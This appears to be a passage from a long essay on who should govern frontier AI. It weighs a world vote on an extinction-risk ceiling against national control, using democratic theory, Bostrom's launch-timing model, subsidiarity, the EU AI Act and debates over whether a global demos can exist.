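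Song's objection about instability is weak against a world vote on the risk ceiling, because the electorate would always be everyone alive. It is stronger against Shapiro's scheme, which creates a new electorate for each decision. Her objection about size applies fully to a world vote. She cites studies in which very small countries such as Malta have the highest turnout. She also distrusts statistical work suggesting that large populations don't prevent democracy, because one widely used index rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, a century before Swiss women could vote.

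Song also considers and rejects a world state. She fears it could become a tyranny, flatten cultural differences and dilute each person's voice, and that a dominant country might use it to project power. The proposal doesn't create a world state, but a body able to stop an American company from training a system would need some of a state's power. Her conclusion leaves some room for such a body, because she objects to affectedness only as the sole or primary basis for an electorate. She accepts it as a supplement, for instance to give resident foreigners voting rights. A world vote on one question, with everything else left to states, is arguably also a supplement, but a far larger one than any she discusses.

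### Criticism of the common world

Song agrees with Christiano's conclusion about the state but not his reasoning. She doubts that citizens of a state have distinctively equal stakes, because people's fundamental interests increasingly depend on people in other countries.

Holder (2011), in *Democratic Authority From the Outside Looking In*, disputes the same premise for groups within a single state. States tie different groups into their institutions on different terms, so living under one government doesn't guarantee a common world. Her main example is the Saanich First Nations on the Canadian coast. Canadian law banned the potlatch, a central ceremony of indigenous peoples in the region, and removed children from their families. The state, she argues, designed its laws to dilute indigenous people's numbers and weaken their communities. Saanich people's interests became connected with those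 of settlers only after the state forced them to share decisions.

She argues that Christiano's theory turns an injustice into a duty, since it requires the Saanich to give an equal vote to the people the state imposed on them. She thinks a wrongful connection does not entitle the people who made it or profited from it to be included.

Christiano replied that the common world is an ideal type, a clear case that helps us to recognise equal stakes. Its boundaries are vague, and he guesses that in many states 80 to 90 per cent of people belong to one. He agrees that conquest violates equality, and recommends partial autonomy or consultation for the peoples who suffered it, but he puts treating people justly now ahead of undoing the original wrong. He also thinks that people in separate common worlds have some decisions to make together. Canadians and Europeans, for example, should have some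 say in what happens in the United States, and for now they get it when their governments negotiate with Washington.

He hopes for a global political community in the long term, but thinks it unwise to risk the limited justice that states have achieved for a gain that is still speculative.

The most useful part of his reply for the AI proposal is his point that a common world is sufficient for equal stakes but not necessary. People who don't share a world could still have equal stakes in something, and an equal vote on it would then be fair.

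### Extinction as the exception

Extinction looks like the best candidate, since everyone has one life to lose.

Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, comes close to this argument when he discusses climate change. The political theorist Laura Valentini had argued against Christiano that people should have a say in proportion to their stakes, and that Bangladeshis have more at stake in climate policy than the British. Lefkowitz replies that in the long run both have an equal interest in capping the world's temperature, even if they want different caps. He suggests that climate policy may be one of very few matters in which everyone on Earth has a significant and roughly equal stake. Extinction risk seems to be another such matter.

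Lefkowitz also thinks Christiano skips an earlier question, whether people need common rules at all. If two groups can treat each other justly by limiting their dealings, they are free to remain apart. Most trade rules are optional in this sense. But the nurse in Nairobi can't limit her dealings with a company whose project might kill her. The host state could protect her by forbidding the project, and on Lefkowitz's view justice might require only that, not a world electorate. But a ban would also harm people abroad if the project would have produced a cure they needed.

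Instead of a global assembly, Christiano proposes what he calls a fair democratic association, in which representative governments freely negotiate agreements. Álvarez (2016) describes it as the best feasible option in Christiano's account. States can refuse a bad deal, and those with more at stake can put more time and energy into the talks. Lefkowitz adds that those states will probably also get a greater say because of their bargaining power.

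Negotiation between countries works better for trade than for extinction risk. A country can avoid the effects of a trade deal by refusing it, but refusing an agreement on the risk ceiling leaves it exposed to whatever risks other countries take. Kenya also has as much at stake as anyone and very little to bargain with, since it has no frontier developers whose work it could agree to stop. Christiano approves of negotiation only if nobody takes unfair advantage, and that condition would be hard to meet when one state creates the risk of extinction and the other is only exposed to it.

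So the case for an equal world vote depends heavily on the claim that everyone has an equal stake in the risk ceiling. Lefkowitz's defence of such claims is inadequate. He separates a person's interest in a question from her interest in a particular answer, and concludes that disabled and able-bodied people have an equal stake in rules on access to public buildings. But a wheelchair user who can't enter the town hall without a ramp has a greater stake in a rule about ramps. Stakes in the risk ceiling also have to be judged by comparing how each person would fare under each option, including what she gains if the gamble succeeds and what happens to her if nobody takes it.

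### Two people and one launch date

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes that comparison for people alive today. He likens building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He also supposes that if a superintelligence worked as intended, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

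If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching at once increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years is more than 40 years, which is true for any risk below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Launching now or never are rarely the only choices, because safety research can reduce the risk while people wait. Bostrom therefore works out the best time to launch. Waiting a little longer reduces the risk of catastrophe, but some people die in the meantime and miss the benefits. The best moment comes when those two effects balance, and in his simplest model that is when the risk has fallen to

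(*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *r*)

where *m₀* is the yearly death rate before launch, *m₁* the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk.

Bostrom uses one average death rate for everyone, but the formula works equally well for individuals. As an illustration, suppose the nurse in Nairobi has 50 years left to live and a retired teacher in Osaka has 10. Suppose also that a launch today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, that safety work cuts that risk by a fifth each year, and that both people would get Bostrom's 1,400 years if the launch succeeded.

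| | Nurse, 50 years left | Retired teacher, 10 years left |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at which launching is best | 8% | 31% |
| Preferred delay | about 4 years | none |
| Chance of dying during a 4-year delay | 8% | 33% |
| Expected years of life, launch now | 1,120 | 1,120 |
| Expected years of life, launch after 4 years | about 1,190 | about 865 |

Both would die in an extinction, but they want different things. The nurse gains about 70 expected years from the delay and the teacher loses about 255, so his stake in the date is about three and a half times as large as hers. If power should be proportional to stakes, he should have about three and a half votes for each of hers. An equal vote on this question alone would be unfair to him by Christiano's standard too.

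The result depends on generous assumptions. At the one-in-a-hundred risk in the running case, both people would want to launch immediately, and a limit of one in ten thousand would suit neither. The assumed 1,400 years of life account for much of this. Bostrom also tries a version in which people value each future year 3% less than the one before. If the choice is between launching now and never, that discount cuts the highest risk worth taking from 96% to 39% for the nurse, and from 99% to 76% for the teacher. Both limits fall a long way, but the gap between them grows much wider, so the conflict doesn't depend on anyone living for centuries.

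Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He argues that a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off brings the best launch date forward for the world as a whole.

The case for the poor is weaker than the case for the old because it requires the benefits to reach them, and Bostrom sets aside the possibility that citizens of the leading country would gain more. If the new medicine never reached Nairobi, the nurse would have 50 years left with or without a successful launch, so any risk of extinction would make her worse off. Her stake in the ceiling therefore depends partly on benefit sharing, which the proposal assigns to other people.

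### Objections to counting years

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects to Bostrom's whole approach, which he says leaves out future generations and most of what people actually want. He thinks most ordinary people, if asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for a life of a thousand years, would find even 1% absurd. Bostrom also doesn't discuss consent. Häggström thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, but he considers it reasonable to require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, which is very close to a world vote on the ceiling.

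On the forum LessWrong, a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The reply was that the paper deliberately considers only the interests of existing people, which might be one of several perspectives in a complete view. Bostrom concedes in the paper that people's stated preferences may differ from the ones he calculates. For example, an old man who loves his grandchild may want to wait. Bostrom thinks such feelings might roughly cancel out, because the young also love their parents, but that argument covers only people who are already alive.

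These objections weaken Bostrom's numbers more than the point that stakes are unequal. If people care about their grandchildren, future generations or the world not ending, the teacher becomes less eager and his stake moves closer to the nurse's. But the two may still not be equal, and someone who is dying and has no family may still want a much higher ceiling than almost anyone else. One advantage of a vote over any such calculation is that the teacher can decide for himself how much his grandchildren matter.

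In a world vote on the ceiling, people close to death could become the persistent minority that Christiano worries about. The world's median age is in the early thirties, and by Bostrom's reasoning healthy young people can accept a delay. Bostrom sees a related danger in a single international body with broad control over timing. If the people with influence are never very old or very sick, they might postpone the launch indefinitely, with each new cohort finding its own reasons for delay. The old are a less closed group than an ethnic minority, since most young people will join them, but a patient with two years to live will die before the majority ages.

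Every country has this conflict, since Kenya and the United States both have healthy young people and dying old ones. National governments already give the two groups equal votes on pensions and hospitals, and Christiano considers that fair because the old can make up for losing on one issue by winning on others. They could not do that in a world electorate that voted only on the ceiling.

Keeping the decision in the host state would restore it only for old Americans. The teacher in Osaka would go from a little over a quarter of the say his stake deserves, relative to the nurse's, to none.

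## Subsidiarity: which level should hold which part

The arguments about the risk ceiling have so far concerned who is entitled to vote on it. Countries that share power with a higher authority usually ask instead which level of government should do a given task. They follow subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where lower ones cannot do the task well enough. The proposal appears to be a simple application of this principle. The world would set the risk ceiling because a country such as Kenya cannot protect its people from an extinction that begins elsewhere. Kenya would keep control of local deployment because it can regulate its own hospitals.

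### What the rule requires

The best-known version of subsidiarity is Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union. It applies where both the EU and its member states can make law. The EU may act there only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve an aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better "by reason of the scale or effects of the proposed action". Under Article 5(4), the EU must then do no more than the aim requires.

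In *Survey Article* (1998), the Norwegian philosopher Andreas Føllesdal defines subsidiarity slightly differently from the treaty, leaving tasks with lower-level units unless a higher-level one would be more efficient or effective. Suppose national regulators catch 80% of unsafe AI products and an EU regulator would catch 95%. On Føllesdal's definition, the EU would take over because it would catch more. Under the treaty, it would take over only if 80% were insufficient, and the treaty has no measure of sufficiency.

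Føllesdal argued that politicians had reached apparent agreement on subsidiarity only by keeping it vague. The EU had adopted the principle in the Maastricht treaty, where it helped to calm fears of centralisation, but it can also justify centralisation. The European Parliament's fact sheet *The principle of subsidiarity* describes it as both safeguarding the member states' ability to act and authorising the EU to step in where it can do better.

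### Doing the job well or governing oneself

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) takes two arguments for subsidiarity from Føllesdal's work. The first, based on performance, is that a task should go to the lowest level that can do it effectively. The second, based on self-government, is that communities gain something by running their own affairs, even when a more distant authority would run them better.

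A later book, Føllesdal's *Subsidiarity*, puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to centralise. So under either reading, advocates of a world body have to make the case. They need to show that it would do the job better and, if self-government counts as well as performance, that the improvement is worth what people lose when they stop deciding for themselves, which is much harder to measure.

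The burden of proof matters most where nobody has good evidence, because the lower level then keeps the power by default. Nobody can measure the extinction risk of a single project, so a host state might say that the world body has failed to make its case. But advocates of world-level control don't need that measurement. They need to show that states acting separately cannot keep the risk down to whatever level their people would accept, and they can do so by pointing out that each country is exposed to the others' risks.

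A host state could also claim to be the right level because it is closest to the decision. Da Silva and Weinstock, in *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, define subsidiarity as a presumption in favour of the authority closest to the decision, or to the people affected by it or subject to it. For a school, the same authority is usually closest to both the decision and the people. For the risk ceiling, the host state is closest to the decision, but most of the people affected live elsewhere.

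Føllesdal's later book helps to choose between these. He separates conceptions of subsidiarity that protect local units from interference, whatever they do, from conceptions based on what serves individual people. He finds the first group less convincing because they set no standard for how a local authority treats people inside or outside its borders. On his view, a host state could not invoke subsidiarity to prevent interference while its companies endangered the nurse in Nairobi. In *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle in International Law*, he also rejects using the principle to defend the central place of state consent in international law.

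### The four questions under each reading

The two readings agree on some parts of a decision about frontier AI and disagree on others:

| Question | Level likely to perform best | Level that protects self-government |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ceiling | The world, or all the host states acting together | The world, unless only the host state's freedom counts |
| Release | Whoever can test systems well, and the world for systems that anyone can copy | Each country, for what it admits |
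| Local deployment | Usually the country, but a higher regulator where the country lacks expertise | The country |
| Benefit sharing | The country at home; across borders it depends on the aim | The country at home; across borders, states by agreement |

People who value self-government have a reason to support the risk ceiling, even if it restricts American self-government for everyone's safety, because extinction would end self-government in every country, including Kenya. They would want the ceiling to set a maximum level of risk, as the proposal already does, and to let each state choose how its companies comply. Article 5(4) of the Treaty on European Union would require the same of the EU.

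Whether a host state could veto the ceiling depends on which tradition of subsidiarity people follow. Føllesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli (2015) compare five in *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle*. The Calvinist thinker Johannes Althusius thought that a central authority should act only where all members agree that they benefit, so on his view the United States could block the ceiling. Economic federalism gives power over a public good, a benefit that nobody can be excluded from, to the whole population that enjoys it, and lets that population overrule members who won't contribute. Safety from extinction is such a good, so on this view the world could overrule the United States.

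The two readings disagree most clearly over local deployment. Suppose a world medical regulator would catch 95 of every 100 faulty X-ray systems and Kenya's health ministry would catch 70. Someone who cares about performance would give the decision to the world regulator, while someone who cares about self-government would leave it with the ministry, perhaps with the world regulator as an adviser.

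Poorer countries may not want as much independence as the second view would give them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports interviews about how to govern AI systems that are openly shared for public benefit. Interviewees who took the developing countries' side preferred strong guidance from the top that each country could adapt, because writing rules from scratch is expensive. Interviewees from developed countries put more emphasis on subsidiarity and local experiments. The interviews were about guidance rather than binding orders, so they don't show that Kenya would hand over the decision itself.

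Subsidiarity suggests treating different kinds of release differently. A country's power to refuse a system has some effect if the developer sells access through its own computers, but very little if the developer publishes the system for anyone to copy. That power doesn't help a country when the host state withholds a system.

Which level should handle benefit sharing across borders depends on the aim. States are the right level if the aim is for each country to prosper by its own efforts, but no single state can give people in Nairobi and San Francisco similar access to new medicines, if that is the aim. Føllesdal notes that theories that protect states from interference ignore the distribution of wealth between them, while others support obligations to poorer states, for instance because the starting points were unfair.

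### Are a few host states enough?

Subsidiarity favours the lowest level that can do the job, and for keeping extinction risk low, that level may be well below the global one. Only a few countries host frontier developers. If their governments agreed on a ceiling for extinction risk and enforced it, people in other countries would be as safe as if the whole world had voted for it. A world constituency would then be unnecessary under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, because the states could achieve the aim themselves.

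The host states are probably able to do this but may not be willing. In Canada, which has faced a similar problem, the Supreme Court decides whether a subject belongs to the federal government partly by asking whether the provinces are unable to deal with it. Føllesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli ask what should happen when a province is able but unwilling to act. They find that, depending on the conception of subsidiarity, the province might have immunity or a majority might overrule it.

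Nobody can apply subsidiarity without first choosing an aim. If the aim is a low risk, an agreement among host states might be enough. If the aim is a risk that the people exposed to it have accepted, a few governments cannot achieve it without asking everyone else. Føllesdal says that subsidiarity helps only once the ultimate objectives are given. The legal scholar Gareth Davies, whom he and Muñiz Fraticelli quote, complained that under the EU's principle the EU's own goals are taken for granted and the only question is who should carry them out. Supporters of the proposal therefore also need the all-affected principle, or something like it, to explain why the aim should include acceptance by people outside the host states.

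### Which tasks need international rules

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, offer a more practical test for dividing AI policy between levels. They use four factors that give states a reason to act together:

- Cross-border externalities are effects on people in other countries, such as the danger that an American project poses to Kenyans.
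- Regulatory arbitrage happens when companies move to escape strict rules. If Britain required a year of testing, a developer might train its system somewhere else.
- Uneven governance capacity means that some governments lack the staff or money to regulate well.
- Interoperability is how well national rules fit together. If forty countries each required a different safety test, developers would repeat work and nobody could easily compare the results.

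They apply these factors to nine policy areas. The last column below is a rough match with the four questions and isn't part of their framework.

| Policy area | What it involves | Benefit of international action | Closest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-provider oversight | Supervising companies that supply large-scale computing power | Strong | Risk ceiling |
| Model evaluations | Testing what a model can do | Strong | Risk ceiling, release |
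| Risk management protocols | Setting out how developers handle dangers | Strong | Risk ceiling |
| Incident monitoring | Recording accidents and misuse | Strong | Release, local deployment |
| Content provenance | Showing where images and text came from | Strong | Local deployment |
| Chip distribution | Deciding who gets AI chips | Lower or mixed | Benefit sharing |
| Data privacy | Protecting personal information | Lower or mixed | Local deployment |
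| Data provenance | Recording where training data came from | Lower or mixed | Local deployment |
| Bias mitigation | Reducing unfair treatment by AI systems | Lower or mixed | Local deployment |

The results fit the proposal fairly well. The areas closest to the risk ceiling all come out as worth internationalising, and most of those closest to local deployment don't. Content provenance is an exception, probably because a fake video made in one country can spread in any other.

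Dennis and colleagues' nine areas cover tasks that surround the choice of how much risk to accept, such as testing models and supervising the suppliers of computing power, but not the choice itself. Their factors also concern what states gain by cooperating. A government that expected large profits from a high risk ceiling might have strong reasons to share test results but none to share the decision about the ceiling. The framework is therefore good evidence for an international testing agency, but offers little evidence for or against a world electorate.

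The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that worked on the report, makes a stronger recommendation in its summary, *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?* It concludes that the four areas where cooperation has low or mixed benefits should be governed nationally, or at least with less internationalisation. That doesn't quite follow, since cooperation might still be worthwhile if its drawbacks were small.

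The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the same four problems as reasons for coordination, then adds that coordination limits national sovereignty, reduces experiments with different rules and can take a long time to negotiate. It leaves open where the benefits of coordination outweigh these drawbacks. Having fewer experiments matters for hospital rules, which countries can copy from one another, but much less for the risk ceiling.

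So far, countries have agreed more about what to regulate than about how. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all twenty covered the same four functions in similar terms and drew on the same few international documents, but differed in nearly everything else. A quarter of the rules applied to a single sector, such as finance or the courts, and these were the main form of AI regulation in places without general AI legislation. So national governments are already handling local deployment, much as the proposal would have them do, though their rules may not be fully compatible.

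### The European Union's working division

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, splits supervision between the EU and its member states. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses its AI Office to supervise companies that develop general-purpose models. Companies that turn such models into products mostly answer to national authorities.

Suppose a firm in Lyon builds a chatbot for hospitals on an American model. French regulators check the chatbot, and the Commission checks the American developer. If the French can't finish their investigation because the developer won't give them information about the model, they can ask the AI Office to get it.

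This resembles the proposal, with the Commission in place of the world body and France in place of Kenya. The Act's dividing line is also easier to apply, because officials can usually tell a model from a product built on it, while they might argue for years about whether a rule concerns extinction. Even so, the middle-power study found that only the EU and South Korea define the models they regulate by a property of the model itself and pair that definition with a numerical trigger, such as the amount of computing power used in training.

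Supervision is harder to assign when one company makes both the model and the product, as OpenAI does with its GPT models and ChatGPT. The 2024 text gave the AI Office the powers of a national regulator over such products but did not make those powers exclusive, so both the AI Office and a national authority could claim authority over the same chatbot.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to end the overlap in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The AI Office alone would supervise products whose makers had also developed the underlying model, along with AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. Regulated products such as medical devices were an exception, so national authorities would have continued to supervise X-ray software. Governments sought further exceptions during the negotiations, for areas such as policing and border control,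 and the Omnibus became law in July 2026.

The boundary case is common. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell products built on their own models, including some of the most widely used AI products in the world. A rule that sounds like an exception would move all of these to the higher level unless a specific carve-out applied. If a world body supervised frontier models under such a rule, it could easily end up supervising the chatbot a Kenyan teacher uses to plan her lessons.

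The Act's division also has a short record. The Commission could not fine model developers until August 2026, so it has had little time to test its powers against a company that resists.

### Whether authority drifts upward

Critics of a world body worry that it would exceed its mandate. *How to Sharpen a Dull Sword*, a legal article on the EU by Ritzer, Ruttloff and Linhart, describes a centralising tendency as inherent in the EU and supposedly in every federal or supranational system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a federal-level court often interprets the constitution when the levels of a federation disagree, and its rulings often move power to the centre.

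Canada's test of provincial inability was meant to limit the federal government, but according to Føllesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, it has served to justify more federal power. They cite the legal scholar Eugénie Brouillet, who found that the Supreme Court used the test less often after 1988. The court preferred to uphold federal laws under the powers listed in the constitution, even if it had to stretch those powers.

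A strong international body can also affect matters outside its field. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, describe how negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflict with the World Trade Organization. The organisation did not need to claim any power over the environment to have this effect.

With AI, powers could drift to the world body through a series of reasonable steps. The body begins by limiting the risk of training projects. Someone points out that a published model can be retrained into something more dangerous, so the body takes over decisions about release. Then an expert shows that using AI in power grids would make a loss of control harder to reverse, so it takes over decisions about local deployment too. Rost sees a similar pressure in an imagined case where a superintelligent AI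 governs a few limited matters. If the AI is better than any human institution at every task, there is always a reason to give it another. The same pressure would apply, more weakly, to a world agency that employed most of the world's best evaluators.

The usual protections against drift are the rights to leave and to veto. Føllesdal gives the example of Ganda society, in what is now Uganda, where the head of a tribe could withdraw from the chief's jurisdiction, which gave the chief a reason to serve the tribes' interests. But a risk ceiling that a host state can leave or veto does not protect anyone, so the proposal has to rely on weaker safeguards, such as a narrow mandate, fixed terms and rules that expire unless states renew them.

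A world body on AI might end up with nearly every country as a member and no power to stop a single project, and this may be a likelier danger than drift. Cihon and colleagues argue that international agreements face a choice between wide membership and strict rules. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join without a Senate vote. Cihon and colleagues also warn that a poorly designed central body might be worse than a patchwork, because it could block better efforts.

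### Starting at home

Others argue that national governance should come first. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that the American government license private bodies to certify developers. Developers that opt in would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. He thinks the United States should focus on getting its own system right and could export it later.

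Speed is the best reason to leave some decisions with national governments. Ball estimates that a capability which is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within a year, so many more people will have it. International negotiation is much slower. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to agree a 26% cut in tariffs, while in a later round 125 parties took 91 months to agree a 38% cut. They expect AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have far more at stake in the technology and know far more about it than the others.

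Ball also points out that frontier developers are few, so a government can oversee them without hiring many more staff. This makes national rules a useful first step even for someone who wants a world ceiling, because the world body would need host states to inspect companies and enforce its limit. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) take an intermediate position in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They would expand networks of governments and other bodies instead of consolidating AI governance in one place, and think only networks can keep up with the technology.

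Neither approach gives the nurse in Nairobi any control over the ceiling. Under Ball's plan, her safety depends on what American officials and certifiers require and on companies choosing to take part. If Washington later exports its system, other countries will adopt a level of risk that Americans chose. National rules could come first and avoid this if they covered testing and inspection but did not set the ceiling.

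### Who decides where the line runs

People have to agree on aims before they can agree on what counts as a harm to others. Suppose a host state lets its companies publish powerful models. The world body objects that this raises extinction risk, and the host state replies that publication is ordinary industrial policy. Føllesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli describe a similar dispute over tax, in which one province cuts its taxes to attract business and the others complain that they now have to cut theirs. The first province may not accept that it has harmed anyone, because it doesn't share their aim of redistributing income.

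Føllesdal therefore concludes that subsidiarity alone cannot settle conflicts between authorities. The traditions that he and Muñiz Fraticelli compare also differ on who may interpret the principle. Althusius's approach requires the members' consent, while the Catholic tradition lets the centre decide, which works better in a church with one accepted hierarchy than among states.

The EU uses a mixture. Under a protocol in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, anyone proposing a law has to give evidence, including figures wherever possible, that the EU can do better than its member states. National parliaments then have eight weeks to object. If parliaments holding a third of the votes object, or a quarter for some matters of policing and justice, the Commission has to review the proposal but may keep it. By 2020 this had happened three times. The Commission withdrew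 a proposal on the right to strike and went ahead with a European public prosecutor and new rules for workers posted abroad. The EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision, and in the first thirty years of subsidiarity it did not annul any law for breaching the principle.

The record could mean that the EU rarely oversteps, or that its court favours the EU over member states. Either way, it would not reassure a host state that distrusted a world court. But letting host states judge their own cases would be worse, since each could call its most dangerous project a domestic matter.

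A precise mandate would reduce disputes. The Canadian court has held that a matter of national concern must be single, distinct and indivisible. Unlike "AI safety", the risk ceiling passes that test, because it is one number that applies to everybody. The world body could then set the number and block projects above it, but it could not order anyone to build, buy or use a system.

The parties would still have to agree on who estimates the risk of each project. Under a risk ceiling of one in ten thousand, an estimate of one in a hundred would stop a project, and an estimate of one in a million would let it through. If the world body controlled the estimating agency, it could extend the world's authority by raising the estimates, and if the host state controlled the agency, it could remove that authority by lowering them. The obvious compromise is a panel appointed by both sides with a neutral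 chair, as is common in international arbitration. The panel would need a rule for deadlock. Stopping the project would put the burden of the uncertainty on the host state, while letting it proceed would put that burden on everyone.

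## Could the world's population act as one constituency?

Under the proposal, a host state and a world body would share control of the panel that estimates risks, and the world body would answer to everyone alive. People who decide something together have to understand roughly what they are deciding and accept losing. Sceptics doubt that humanity can do either. Their slogan is "no global demos, no global democracy", where a demos is a people that governs itself.

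### What the slogan could mean

Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, finds four objections in the slogan her title questions and argues that none of them defeats the ideal of global democracy. She requires only that the ideal be desirable, reachable without excessive moral harm, and not shown to be impossible. She points out that nobody in a society built on slavery could have proved that abolition would work, but it was still worth pursuing.

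Valentini thinks some decisions apply to everyone on Earth whichever test of membership people use, so she rejects some sceptics' claim that a world democracy would have nothing to decide. If the test is coercion, every state's border controls restrain the people outside it. If the test is being affected, climate change, trade and finance all qualify. Extinction risk is a clearer case than any of these. In reply to Christiano, Valentini argues that people's say should match their stakes. Critics object that nobody will agree on how to measure a stake, but she notes that defenders of equal votes need a measure too, because they have to show that stakes are roughly equal.

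Valentini accepts the objection that the world's people cannot govern themselves together at present because they lack the mutual trust and shared principles that democracies depend on. She imagines a world climate organisation voting democratically to make the United States, as a polluter, take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives, which are about to go under water. She finds it almost unthinkable that such a vote would pass, and expects the United States would ignore it if it did. She concludes that even world bodies with a single subject would not function under present conditions.

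That conclusion counts against the proposal, although her example requires more of a country than a risk ceiling would. Millions of refugees would change daily life across the United States, while a ceiling would mainly stop a few companies from starting certain projects. A refusal is still easy to imagine in both cases, since a government that believes it is racing China would regard the ceiling as a large sacrifice.

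Other sceptics think a world demos could never exist, and they give several reasons:

- People feel solidarity only with their own nation. Valentini replies that citizens of large democracies are already strangers to one another, and that a jobless Spaniard may feel closer to a jobless American than to a Spanish banker.
- Free people will always disagree about morality, so only a despot could make the whole world agree. This argument comes from John Rawls and Immanuel Kant. Valentini replies that a democracy needs agreement only on some fundamentals, and that Canada and India manage with deep differences.
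- Nobody could keep up with world politics. She answers that parties already digest national politics for voters, and that members of the European Parliament mostly vote with their party rather than their country.

The last objection is that a world people could form only after suffering under a world despot, because peoples have formed by fighting despots. Valentini replies that communities have also joined together out of fear of violence. Fear of AI might unite people in the same way, though it would have to be widely shared.

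Her arguments support global democracy as a distant ideal worth working towards, which helps the proposal less than it seems to. A risk ceiling is useful only if it is in place before dangerous projects begin. A global people that takes fifty years to form would be too late to set one for a company that plans to start training next year.

Another part of Valentini's argument might imply that voters should not set the ceiling on risk. She holds that no democratic vote can authorise slavery or murder, and that international law should outlaw cross-border harms that foreseeably leave people's most basic rights unmet. Perhaps 51% of humanity has no more right than a host state to gamble with other people's lives. But a right to face no risk at all would forbid every project, including one that might cure the nurse in Nairobi of a fatal disease, so someone still has to decide how much risk to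 allow. A treaty could set an absolute maximum that no majority may exceed and let voters choose a limit below it.

### A people for one question

*Can there be a global demos?* (List and Koenig-Archibugi, 2009) offers a more precise test of whether a group can govern itself. It defines a demos as a set of people, chosen by a suitable rule of membership, who can organise themselves democratically and act together much as a state does, even if they have not yet done so. Passengers who happen to share a subway carriage are not acting as a group, but they could start. A population in the middle of a civil war could not act as a group, even if justice required it to share a government.

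Their account also allows a separate demos for each set of issues, which the proposal needs. People might be able to decide together about extinction risk even if they could never agree on taxes or religion.

List and Koenig-Archibugi look for two signs that a group can act as one constituency. Its preferences must be coherent enough to establish what it wants, and it must be cohesive enough to carry out decisions that some members dislike. They think coherence usually requires members to agree on what a question is about, which they call meta-agreement, but not on the answer. For example, people who disagree about how much to spend on hospitals can still agree that the options run from less to more.

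The risk ceiling does well on this test because it is a number. Suppose five voters favour ceilings of one in a million, one in 100,000, one in 10,000, one in 1,000 and one in 100, and each likes a ceiling less the further it is from their favourite. The middle voter's choice, one in 10,000, beats every alternative by at least three votes to two. The economist Duncan Black proved that the middle choice always wins when everyone's preferences fit a single line in this way, so a group of any size can reach a coherent decision.

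Preferences about AI might not fit the line. Here is an illustrative world of three equal groups:

| | Favourite | Second choice | Least liked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Strict ceiling | Loose ceiling | No ceiling |
| Moderate | Loose ceiling | No ceiling | Strict ceiling |
| Competitive | No ceiling | Strict ceiling | Loose ceiling |

The competitive group prefers no ceiling, but if there has to be one, it wants one strict enough to stop its rivals too. Two-thirds of people then prefer strict to loose, two-thirds prefer loose to none, and two-thirds prefer none to strict. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. If the chair first puts loose against none and then the winner against strict, the strict ceiling wins. If the chair first puts strict against loose and then the winner against none, the result is no ceiling.

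Circles like this seem to be rare. List and Koenig-Archibugi found surprisingly little evidence of them in studies of real preferences, though none of those studies covered a population spread over many countries.

Their test case is the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. When talks began in the 1990s, one group of governments wanted a strong, independent court. Another feared that great powers would misuse a court and wanted a weak one or none. A third wanted the court under the UN Security Council. The three groups' preferences probably formed a circle like the one in the table. In July 1998, after three years of formal talks, 120 governments voted for a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained.

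List and Koenig-Archibugi attribute much of the change to discussion. Supporters of a strong court made little use of threats or rewards, and more than 800 organisations joined a coalition that campaigned for it. Non-governmental groups gave small countries' delegations legal advice and free translations. The conference chair's single package, which included concessions for the doubters, may have mattered as much as discussion. Most of the support came from states that had not taken a clear position before, so the talks are weaker evidence that discussion can move committed opponents.

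List and Koenig-Archibugi acknowledge that the case uses governments' positions as a stand-in for what their peoples wanted. The case also differs from AI because the court has tried people from other countries even though the United States and China have never joined it, while a risk ceiling that left out both countries would not make anyone much safer.

### Who would keep watch on the representatives

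A people that can make decisions together must also be able to check what its representatives do. In the Oxford University Press case study, Christiano argues that citizens of a democracy rely on parties, interest groups and varied media to tell them what is at stake and who is responsible. He thinks these are far too weak at world level, so elites would rule a global assembly almost unchecked, and the groups able to embarrass it would mostly represent Western concerns.

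He points to the European Union as a warning. It has the most developed international institutions, but no Europe-wide mass parties or unions. It represents some business groups well, but not most other interests. Citizens also have more to learn about it than about their own government, and each has less influence over it.

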